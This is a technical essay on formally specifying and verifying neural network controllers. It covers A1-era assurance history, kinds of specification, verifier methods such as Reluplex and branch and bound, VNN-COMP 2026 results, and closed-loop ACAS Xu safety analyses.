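The best evidence on the limits of proof comes from LOCK, a government-funded project that aimed at A1 and beyond. Smith, who worked on it, puts the labour on its TCB at 211,000 hours, or roughly 105 person-years. The team then used LOCK to build a mail guard, which passes email between classified and less classified networks. In a 90-day study of the guard, the testing team found far more flaws than the assurance team did, as expected, since formal work looks for violations of stated properties while testers look for anything that goes wrong. Smith reasonably concludes that a practical system needs many properties that nobody can specify formally, and that a team which attends only to the provable ones will produce something unusable. The mail guard never completed its A1 evaluation, but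 the National Security Agency adopted it because the agency found the assurance argument convincing.

Roger Schell, who had championed the single ordered scale, disputed these figures. By Smith's account, Schell said they looked nothing like Blacker's and the LOCK team must have applied the A1 process incorrectly. Schell had no documents to support this, and Smith rejects it. At a 2013 panel, Schell also argued that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and he gave Blacker and Multics as examples. But Smith had used Multics systems that received fixes. Too few A1 systems were in use to test Schell's claim properly.

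The formal policy was another weak point. On ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s, the machine gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session. Schaefer recalls that users often closed a file and then found they could not open it again. The Naval Research Laboratory later experimented with handling military email on a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model, and Lipner reports that the system was almost unusable. Exemptions for trusted programs made such systems usable, but each one weakened what the proof established. The military had written rules for clearances and labels long before anyone tried to formalise them, but the formal version still did not fit how people worked.

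## Can the required behaviour of a neural controller be written as a formal specification?

Engineers can usually write a formal specification for a neural controller that works from measured quantities such as distance and speed, but usually not for a network that has to recognise things in camera images. The common claim that learned components are hard to specify formally is therefore too broad. A separate problem is that no neural network of practical size has a readable design between the safety rule and the running program.

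### From the safety rule to the weights

The evidence at class A1 linked a policy to a specification of the design, and that specification to the code. The table shows what a neural controller has at each of these stages.

| Stage | Class A1 | Neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Formal model of the access rules | Safety rule for the machine, such as a minimum distance |
| Design | FTLS, which describes what the TCB does at its interface | No description that a person can read |
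| Implementation | Source code | Weights and the arrangement of the units |
| Evidence that the design follows the policy | Formal proof, with informal arguments where tools fell short | Impossible without a design |
| Evidence that the implementation follows the design | Informal mapping | Impossible without a design |

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that aviation's software standard expects developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. A trained network's frozen weights are as exact as source code, but nobody can trace them this way because no single weight implements any particular requirement.

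A neural controller has no design between the rule and the weights, so its developer must prove the rule directly about the weights. Formal work therefore has to start by proving the implementation, the step that the Orange Book's drafters dropped along with class A2. Boyer and Moore's complaint about proofs that stop at the design does not apply, though.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, divide such a proof into three steps:

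1. The network has a certain property, stated over its raw input and output numbers.
2. Any network with this property behaves acceptably in real units, such as metres and braking force, once ordinary code has converted the measurements into inputs and the outputs into commands.
3. Any component that behaves acceptably in real units keeps the whole program within the safety rule.

Only step 1 depends on the weights. Step 2 can go wrong because the network's numbers do not always correspond to anything real. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 0.0 or 1.0. To save time, developers usually let the verifier check every value in between, including meaningless ones such as 0.97, so it may report a failure that could never occur.

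### Kinds of specification

The example is again the single unit that brakes with force max(0, −0.1 × gap + 0.5 × closing speed + 1). In the formulas below, f is the network, x is its input, and s(t) is the state of the machine and its surroundings at time t.

An *input-output rule* limits the output over a range of inputs:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

For the braking unit, P could be "the gap is at most 20 metres and is closing at 4 metres per second or more", and Q could be "the force is at least 1". A shorter gap or a higher closing speed increases the force, so the force is lowest when the gap is exactly 20 and the speed is exactly 4. It is then −2 + 2 + 1 = 1, so the rule holds.

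*Local robustness* means that small changes to a given input x₀ leave the output nearly unchanged:

for every x: if |x − x₀| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

If the sensors misjudge the gap by up to 1 metre and the closing speed by up to 0.2 metres per second, the unit's force changes by at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Robustness is popular with researchers because it makes sense even when nobody can define the right answer. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying learned components, gives this as the reason robustness remains usable where a full functional specification is impractical or impossible.

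Other requirements concern the closed loop. A *reach-avoid* property requires the machine to arrive somewhere in time without passing through an unsafe state:

for every s(0) in the starting set: s(t) is in the goal set for some t ≤ T, and s(t′) is not in the unsafe set for any t′ ≤ t

*Stability* means that a machine which starts close enough to a desired state s* stays close to it:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if |s(0) − s*| ≤ δ, then |s(t) − s*| ≤ ε for all t ≥ 0

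Engineers usually also want the machine to return to s* eventually, as when a car settles back to its following distance after a bump.

An invariant is a simpler closed-loop property. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) write the safety of an emergency braking system EB as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is a set of safe states. If the system takes over in a safe state, its actions must lead to another safe state. The argument behind the Basic Security Theorem has the same form.

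A closed-loop property depends on the physical system being controlled as well as on the network. Suppose the car ahead has stopped 50 metres away and the braking unit's car is approaching at 10 metres per second. On a dry road, where each unit of force slows the car by 1 metre per second every second, it stops with more than 8 metres to spare. On ice, where each unit of force slows it by only 0.2, it hits the car ahead at over 6 metres per second. The function f is the same in both cases, so no formula about f alone can guarantee that the car stops in time.

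Finally, a *probabilistic requirement* allows some failures but limits how likely they are:

Pr(s(t) is not in the unsafe set for any t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − p

A probabilistic requirement is often the only realistic kind for a system with cameras, because no camera-based detector is right every time. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes a method that models the perception network's errors with confidence intervals, then uses a model checker to determine whether the whole system meets such a requirement. The error model may no longer be valid in a new environment, and the method weakens the guarantee accordingly.

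Formal specification also needs a language with exact mathematical meaning. VNN-LIB, the standard language for network properties and the one used in the field's annual competition, covers mainly input-output rules and local robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues complained in January 2025 that it had no formal definition, and that a one-line robustness formula for small images took a couple of thousand lines to write. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) supplies formal syntax and semantics, but the network itself is stored in a separate file format, ONNX, which still has no formal semantics.

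### Measured distance and pixels

Automatic emergency braking shows how precise a rule can be. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G(moving ⇒ distance > Δ)

G means "at all times", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. Whenever the car is moving, it must be further than Δ from every obstacle. Radar can measure the distance and a wheel sensor can measure the speed, so everyone can agree whether the car has broken the rule.

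The formula still needs work before anyone should rely on it. A car that never moves satisfies it, so the engineers also need a rule against braking without cause. Another driver can cut in and cause a violation that isn't the controller's fault, so they must state what they assume about other road users. They must also choose Δ, which depends on speed and road surface. Engineers commonly meet these difficulties when specifying systems without learned components.

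Now suppose a network receives camera images and must report whether there is a pedestrian in view. The obvious specification is:

for every image x: f(x) = yes if and only if x shows a pedestrian

Nobody can write the last four words of this requirement as a condition on pixels, so it only looks like a formula. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition of "pedestrian", "a person going on foot", which excludes someone in a wheelchair. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" includes them, but also includes the passengers of passing cars. Even a perfect definition in words would not help much, because it might mention legs and heads, which are as hard to define in pixels as pedestrians are.

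There is also no way to formally specify which images a perception network may receive, as *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues) observes. Most possible arrangements of pixels are noise that no camera would produce, and no formula picks out the rest. An input-output rule for such a network would therefore lack both its input condition P and its output condition Q.

Real projects write requirements for such detectors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for an experimental pedestrian braking system. The detector must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar estimates less than four seconds to a collision. The four-second threshold is exact, and the developers checked it against braking distances, but the requirement leaves "pedestrian" to the reader's judgement. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*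 (2023) described high-level metrics for safety and comfort that were "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

This difficulty stems from the kind of problem machine learning is used for. Cordeiro and colleagues note that developers traditionally turn to it when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other. A network is therefore often used where nobody has written down the full behaviour.

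In some cases, the required behaviour can be specified formally. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power. The old algorithm *a* can serve as a complete specification for the network *f*: for every *x* in the operating range, |*f*(*x*) − *a*(*x*)| ≤ ε, where ε is the allowed error. The engineers behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, also wrote formal properties for its networks.

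Many controllers fall between these cases. The engineers know exactly what outcome they want but not which command will produce it at each moment. This is a good reason to train a network, and they can still specify the outcome.

### Specifying the whole system

Even if nobody can specify the detector, it may not need its own specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argue that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system, or of a part large enough to have a precise specification. Their example is the minimum-distance rule, which applies to the vehicle and does not refer to pedestrians or any learned component.

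*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests that a car may only need to distinguish objects from empty space to avoid collisions, and that engineers can specify this task completely and program it conventionally. The safety rule would then not depend on the learned detector, though the car would still benefit from recognising pedestrians, because they can change direction suddenly and deserve more room. This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems cannot have formal specifications, and it reduces the need to define "pedestrian".

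Where the system does rely on the detector, proving that the car keeps its distance requires assumptions about how often the detector misses an obstacle and how far off its position estimates are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence of a wrong assumption. If perception leaves a pedestrian out of the system's internal picture of the scene, all later reasoning can be formally correct for that picture but still be wrong about what is on the street.

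Engineers can write the assumption down as a requirement on the detector. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose that this requirement include the facts to perceive, the detection range in each kind of situation, and limits on uncertainty and delay. This gives exact numbers to aim for, but people still have to label the images to check whether the detector meets them. In their later survey, Seshia and colleagues report deriving constraints on a network's inputs from a rule for the whole system, but acknowledge that these constraints only guide the search for failures and do not specify the network.

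Formal verification also needs a model of the controller's surroundings. Seshia and colleagues themselves doubted in 2016 that anyone could even list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. No car can pass verification if the model allows for every conceivable behaviour of other drivers, but a proof that assumes they are all polite applies to few real streets.

### Specifying by data and operational design domain

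Another reply is to use the examples as the specification. Vidot and colleagues discuss a system that finds runways in camera images. No text or model can describe how a runway looks in all weather, light and sensor conditions, so the developers would use millions of images instead. They would then describe the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, and show that the images represent it properly. The European aviation regulator's learning assurance takes a similar approach.

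Each labelled image in effect specifies the correct output for one input, such as "yes" for an image of a runway. The labels come from people who can recognise runways but can't define them, so the method doesn't need a definition. But the data must then meet the standards for a specification. The 2021 white paper lists correctness, completeness and consistency among the standards, and treats representative data as necessary for completeness.

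Even millions of images specify nothing about the images between them. Statistical learning theory offers a partial remedy in the form of a bound on the difference between a network's true average error r and its error r̂ on the examples:

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The margin ε shrinks with more examples and grows with a more complex network. The usual bounds assume that the examples come from the same mix of conditions as the inputs in service, and they limit only the average error. A detector could have a very low average error and still miss almost every runway in freezing fog, if fog is rare in the data.

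Simulators can fill some of the gaps. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using them to build formal specifications for perception. A simulator renders an image from a list of objects in a scene, so the correct answer for that image is known in advance. If R is this rendering process, the specification is that f(R(s)) = yes for every scene s with a pedestrian in it. This specification is exact, but it covers only images that the simulator can make.

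### Specifying partially

A third approach is to specify only what can be stated exactly and accept that the specification is incomplete. The 2018 paper on automotive software suggests necessary conditions for being a pedestrian, such as being less than 8 feet tall, and sufficient conditions. It also suggests invariants. For example, digitally adding falling snow to a street scene should not change the detector's answer.

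Partial specifications are useful. When the detector's output is uncertain, the car can apply the height condition and treat every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. This is overcautious, but it does not depend on the network's classification. Developers can also use the conditions to generate new training images and to find mistakes.

These properties are a weak basis for certification because a useless detector can satisfy them. System Z posed the same kind of problem for Bell and LaPadula. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image never calls a tall object a pedestrian, never changes its answer when snow falls, and is perfectly robust. Evaluators would notice such a detector at once, but it shows that proving these properties establishes little about how well a detector detects pedestrians. The proofs need to be combined with evidence that the detector usually gives the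 right answer, and that evidence comes from data.

Some recent work tries to state richer conditions in human concepts. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to relate another network's internal numbers to words. A specification can then require that, for a picture of a truck, "metallic" matches better than "ears". This is closer to how people think about trucks than a formula over pixels is, but the meaning of "metallic" now depends on a second learned component that also has no formal specification.

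### Specifications drafted by language models

Writing formulas is slow work for specialists, but language models can now do much of it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models, given a few examples in the prompt and no special training, translate ordinary requirements into temporal logic accurately enough to be useful. The models did worst on requirements about permission, exclusion and the roles of different parties, even when the requirements were short. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports success on three machine-control scenarios, using a process that also separates out requirements that can't be verified against the system model.

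Translation mistakes can be hard to see. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested translation into temporal logic on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems. In one example, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, treated "unless" as a simple negation when the engineers meant "until this happens". In another, it did not allow for the time the system may take to produce its output. Both formulas were syntactically valid, so a verifier would have accepted them.

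In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose a way to catch such errors. Their example is a NASA rover that must keep going along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model lists several possible readings of the English requirement, each written in a restricted form of English with a fixed meaning. A tool then finds concrete situations in which the readings differ, and the engineer accepts or rejects each situation until a single reading remains. The engineer does not need to read any logic, and most of the effort goes into the ambiguous points.

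Better translation will probably make specifications easier to write for controllers with measured inputs. It helps much less with perception, because a formula about pedestrians still depends on some way of identifying pedestrians in the sensor data. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) notes that translation systems often report accuracies above 90 percent, but that many frameworks start from text whose phrases somebody has already matched to logical symbols. In the rover example, Mavridou and colleagues match the symbols to camera images with a vision-language model. The logic is exact, but the rover counts as having met the cone when the similarity between image and caption exceeds 0.4, a threshold that somebody chose.

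A specification derived from an existing program can inherit the programmers' mistakes. This was a risk at the System Development Corporation, where specifiers sometimes derived the FTLS from finished code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines the same risk when a language model sees both the requirement and code that may be wrong, and sorts the resulting specifications into correct, wrong, weak and misled. A verifier can prove that a program meets a weak specification, or one copied from the program's own errors, so a successful proof does not show that the specification is correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore want people to review the drafts against the original requirements and to test them against the behaviour of the physical system.

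## What can be proved about a neural network on its own?

Once engineers have written an input-output rule, a program called a verifier can often analyse the trained weights and prove that the rule holds for every input in a stated region. For a controller with a handful of measured inputs and a few hundred units, the best tools now do this automatically in seconds, whereas specialists had to write the proof for seL4 by hand. Proofs also exist for image networks with millions of weights, but most cover only tiny changes to selected images. Their value for certification depends on how much of the operational design domain they cover.

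### Bounds and cases

A small network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the output must never be negative while both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

The verifier looks for an input in the region that violates the requirement, meaning one with y < 0. If no such input exists, the requirement holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen current tools, several of which begin with a quick search for a counterexample. These tools pick a point in the region and repeatedly move it in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If the search fails, a counterexample may still exist, so the tool must then prove that the region contains none.

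It starts by bounding every unit with an interval. A weighted sum is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their lowest and those with negative weights are at their highest. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1.

That bound is true but too weak. It combines h₁ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. Intervals do not record that the two units share their inputs.

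*Linear relaxation* keeps some of it, by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of a number. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative in this region, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second unit is *undecided*, because its sum z = x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. The graph of a ReLU is a line with a bend at zero, and a straight line between its two ends lies on or above it. If z ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then

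max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

The bound has improved from −1 to −0.5, which is still not enough. (Where a tool needs a line below the bend, it can use αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Some tools adjust these slopes until the final bound is as tight as possible.)

The last step is to split the undecided unit into its two cases:

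- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so the property is proved. If the requirement had been y ≥ 0.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, because the output is 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

On a larger network the tool repeats this in a procedure called *branch and bound*. It splits one unit, tightens the bounds in both cases, drops any case it can prove and splits the others again. Tools can also split the input region, which tends to suit networks with few inputs. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks.

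### Why the cases multiply

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so ten units can give 1,024 cases and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The count is usually far lower, because fixing one unit tightens the bounds on later ones and often decides them too. A small input region also makes the count much lower, because most sums stay on one side of zero and few units are undecided to begin with.

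No clever ordering of the cases is likely to remove the problem altogether. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, where verifying means deciding whether any input satisfies a given set of linear limits on the network's inputs and outputs. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in this case by running the network on a proposed counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists.

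The proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list comes out true, where a clause might be "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can compute this clause:

clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

Each clause gives 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to find out whether the total can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

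This describes the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. But two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One set of test problems in the 2026 competition comes from ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to have more undecided units without changing the function it computes.

A counterexample to a false property is a short list of numbers that anyone can check, but the proof of a true property may consist of a million cases inside the tool. Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, though the 1989 guidelines for A1 proof tools already required them.

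### ACAS Xu in 2017

The first realistic controller to go through this kind of analysis was an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The developers had a lookup table that gave the best advice for each encounter, but at more than 2 gigabytes it was too large for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 neural networks that replaced it took up less than 3 megabytes.

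Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because inputs between the simulated ones could still produce bad advice.

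Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistency by adjusting other values. Only after five repairs to the same unit does it split that unit, considering its active and inactive cases separately. Once the tool had split about 10 percent of the units, the bounds on the remaining units' values often determined which case applied to each. On eight simple test properties with a four-hour limit, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

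The team then tried ten properties of the kind an engineer might write. The times are totals over the networks that Reluplex settled.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 |
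| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
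| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The two properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away, and the property had not allowed for this. The mistake was therefore in the specification, and it was discovered only because the property was false.

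Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary input points. Proofs took much longer when the region around a point was larger. At one point, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input value could change by 0.01 (on the network's own scale) and four hours when it could change by 0.1. *Global* robustness requires that no two nearby inputs anywhere produce very different outputs. Proving it involves two copies of the network and isn't confined to a small region, and the team managed it only for small networks.

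### The same networks in 2026

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) settled all of them within the 116-second limit per instance. They proved 139 and refuted 47.

Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and PyRAT about 10 seconds. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on property 1, which PyRAT proved on all 45 networks in under 3 seconds each. Reluplex had timed out on property 7, which α,β-CROWN showed to be false by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. The newer tools are faster partly because they run on graphics processors, but also because they use better bounds and make better choices of what to split.

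The competition has grown as well. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and the main track had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN, developed by several universities led by the University of Illinois, came first in 2026 and settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, settled 3,108. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled a little under 80 percent.

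A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds, but never splits a unit. It settled 46 percent on a machine without a graphics processor, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives a rough idea of how much the more complex methods add.

The 94 percent depends on which instances the benchmarks include, so a developer can't assume the same share for other properties. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small networks on which α,β-CROWN settled every instance. Without safeNLP, the share falls to 91 percent. The people who propose benchmarks also choose the instances, and often remove the easy ones. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative, and the table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of them. In the table, parameters are a network's weights and biases.

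| Benchmark | Required property | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Suitable advice in a given type of encounter | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| safeNLP | Correct class for rewordings of a sentence | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Estimate is robust, moves in the right direction or stays in range | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
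| Vision transformers | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet-16 | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

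In most image benchmarks, the property to be proved is local robustness. Other properties include limits on prediction error and *monotonicity*, which means that raising an input must never move the output in the wrong direction. A new benchmark contains 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and the leading tools refuted all 50.

### Controllers, cameras and language models

Verification can already handle networks as large as some real controllers. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and its developers meant it to run on board an aircraft. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, provided the networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and seven of the tools settled every instance for them.

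Vision results are harder to judge because parameter counts are misleading. VGGNet-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 instances. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units decided. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, scored 200 on the transformers, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the false properties, so the benchmark is a poor check on wrong claims of proof.

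Those transformers are much smaller than the ones people use. The benchmark's designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one type of operation with a simpler one. The object-detection benchmark is based on YOLO, a popular detector, but its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels. So the competition shows that proofs are possible for these kinds of network, but it doesn't show that a tool could verify the full-size versions.

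Language models are much further out of reach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16. The closest benchmark in the competition is safeNLP, whose networks recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verified network is a classifier with 128 hidden units that takes those numbers as input. The tools prove nothing about the language model, so the proof does not cover a rewording that the model turns into unexpected numbers.

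Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then loses accuracy. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers this way and measured their *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change alters the label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 84 percent of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66 percent for changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. A network trained and verified for changes of up to 8 steps had an ordinary accuracy of 57 percent and a certified accuracy of 35 percent.

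Some of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy comes from real counterexamples, and some from the verifier running out of time. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85 percent, but its certified accuracy was 60 percent. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 14 percent of images for the wider network, compared with 7 percent for the narrower one.

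### How much of the operating range does a proof cover?

A proof covers every input in its region, which no amount of testing can do, but it establishes nothing about inputs outside the region. These regions are often very small. One benchmark for indoor robots tests whether verifiers can prove that a classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of the 100 instances, but a robot's camera moves much further than a hundredth of a millimetre between frames.

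The regions in the ACAS Xu study are larger, but they still leave out most encounters. Of the ten properties, only property 7 covered the whole range, which includes all directions, all distances up to 60,760 feet and every combination of speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. That property was false. Property 6 has the largest region for which Reluplex proved anything, and it covers about one two-thousandth of the whole range by volume. Property 3, the head-on approach, covers about one forty-millionth. Volume is a crude measure, because a head-on approach matters far more than most other encounters.

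For a controller with few inputs, this is more a problem of effort than of principle. A verifier can keep splitting a region with five inputs into smaller pieces until it has checked them all, and engineers can write more properties until every important situation has one. In the *cersyve* benchmark, the properties must hold in every state within fixed limits. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving half and refuting half.

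The same approach fails for images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each input's range once gives more than 10⁹²⁴ pieces. Since no formula can pick out the realistic images, verifiers check inputs close to images that somebody has already collected and labelled.

The pictures a car takes in service will almost never fall inside those regions, since two photographs of the same street taken a second apart usually differ by more than 2 brightness steps in many pixels. If 66 percent of the test images have a certificate, then about 66 percent of new images from the same mix of conditions should qualify for one too, but this is only an estimate. A fast enough verifier could also analyse each new image as it arrives, but since nobody has labelled that image, it could prove only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right.

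Vidot and colleagues reach a similar judgement for aviation, where systems must work safely in all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. In their view, robustness only partly demonstrates that a learned component performs its intended function.

An A1 proof applied only to the design, but it covered every access that any program could request. A proof about a neural network applies to the actual weights but usually covers only a small part of the inputs. For a controller with a few measured inputs, a proof can cover the weights and the whole input range, provided that somebody writes properties for that range. Even then, it covers only the network's output. Katz and colleagues proved that a collision-avoidance network outputs "strong right" when an intruder approaches closely from the left, but whether the two aircraft then miss each other depends on how they fly.

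## What can be proved about a network together with the machine it steers?

Engineers can prove that a neural controller keeps a machine safe if they know the machine's equations of motion and it has few state variables. *State variables* are the numbers, such as position and speed, that together describe the machine at a given moment. Current proofs mostly involve two to twelve of them. The proofs are about the equations, so they apply to a real machine only as far as its motion follows those equations.

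### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

A proof about the network alone covers one command at a time. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified always output a turn advisory when an intruder approaches head-on, but the turn may come too late, or the next advisory may reverse it.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the same networks prevent collisions. Their model has eight state variables for the horizontal positions and velocities of both aircraft. All their assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each instruction immediately and exactly, both speeds are constant, and the intruder flies straight.

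They worked backwards from collisions, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. They divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second before each. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there, then repeated the calculation for the second before that. Rounding the positions, speeds and headings left a finite number of cases on which to run the networks. If a chain of these steps led back beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter could end in a collision.

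The search usually found such a chain in less than a minute, and the collisions still happened when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, but the system turned it back into that path.

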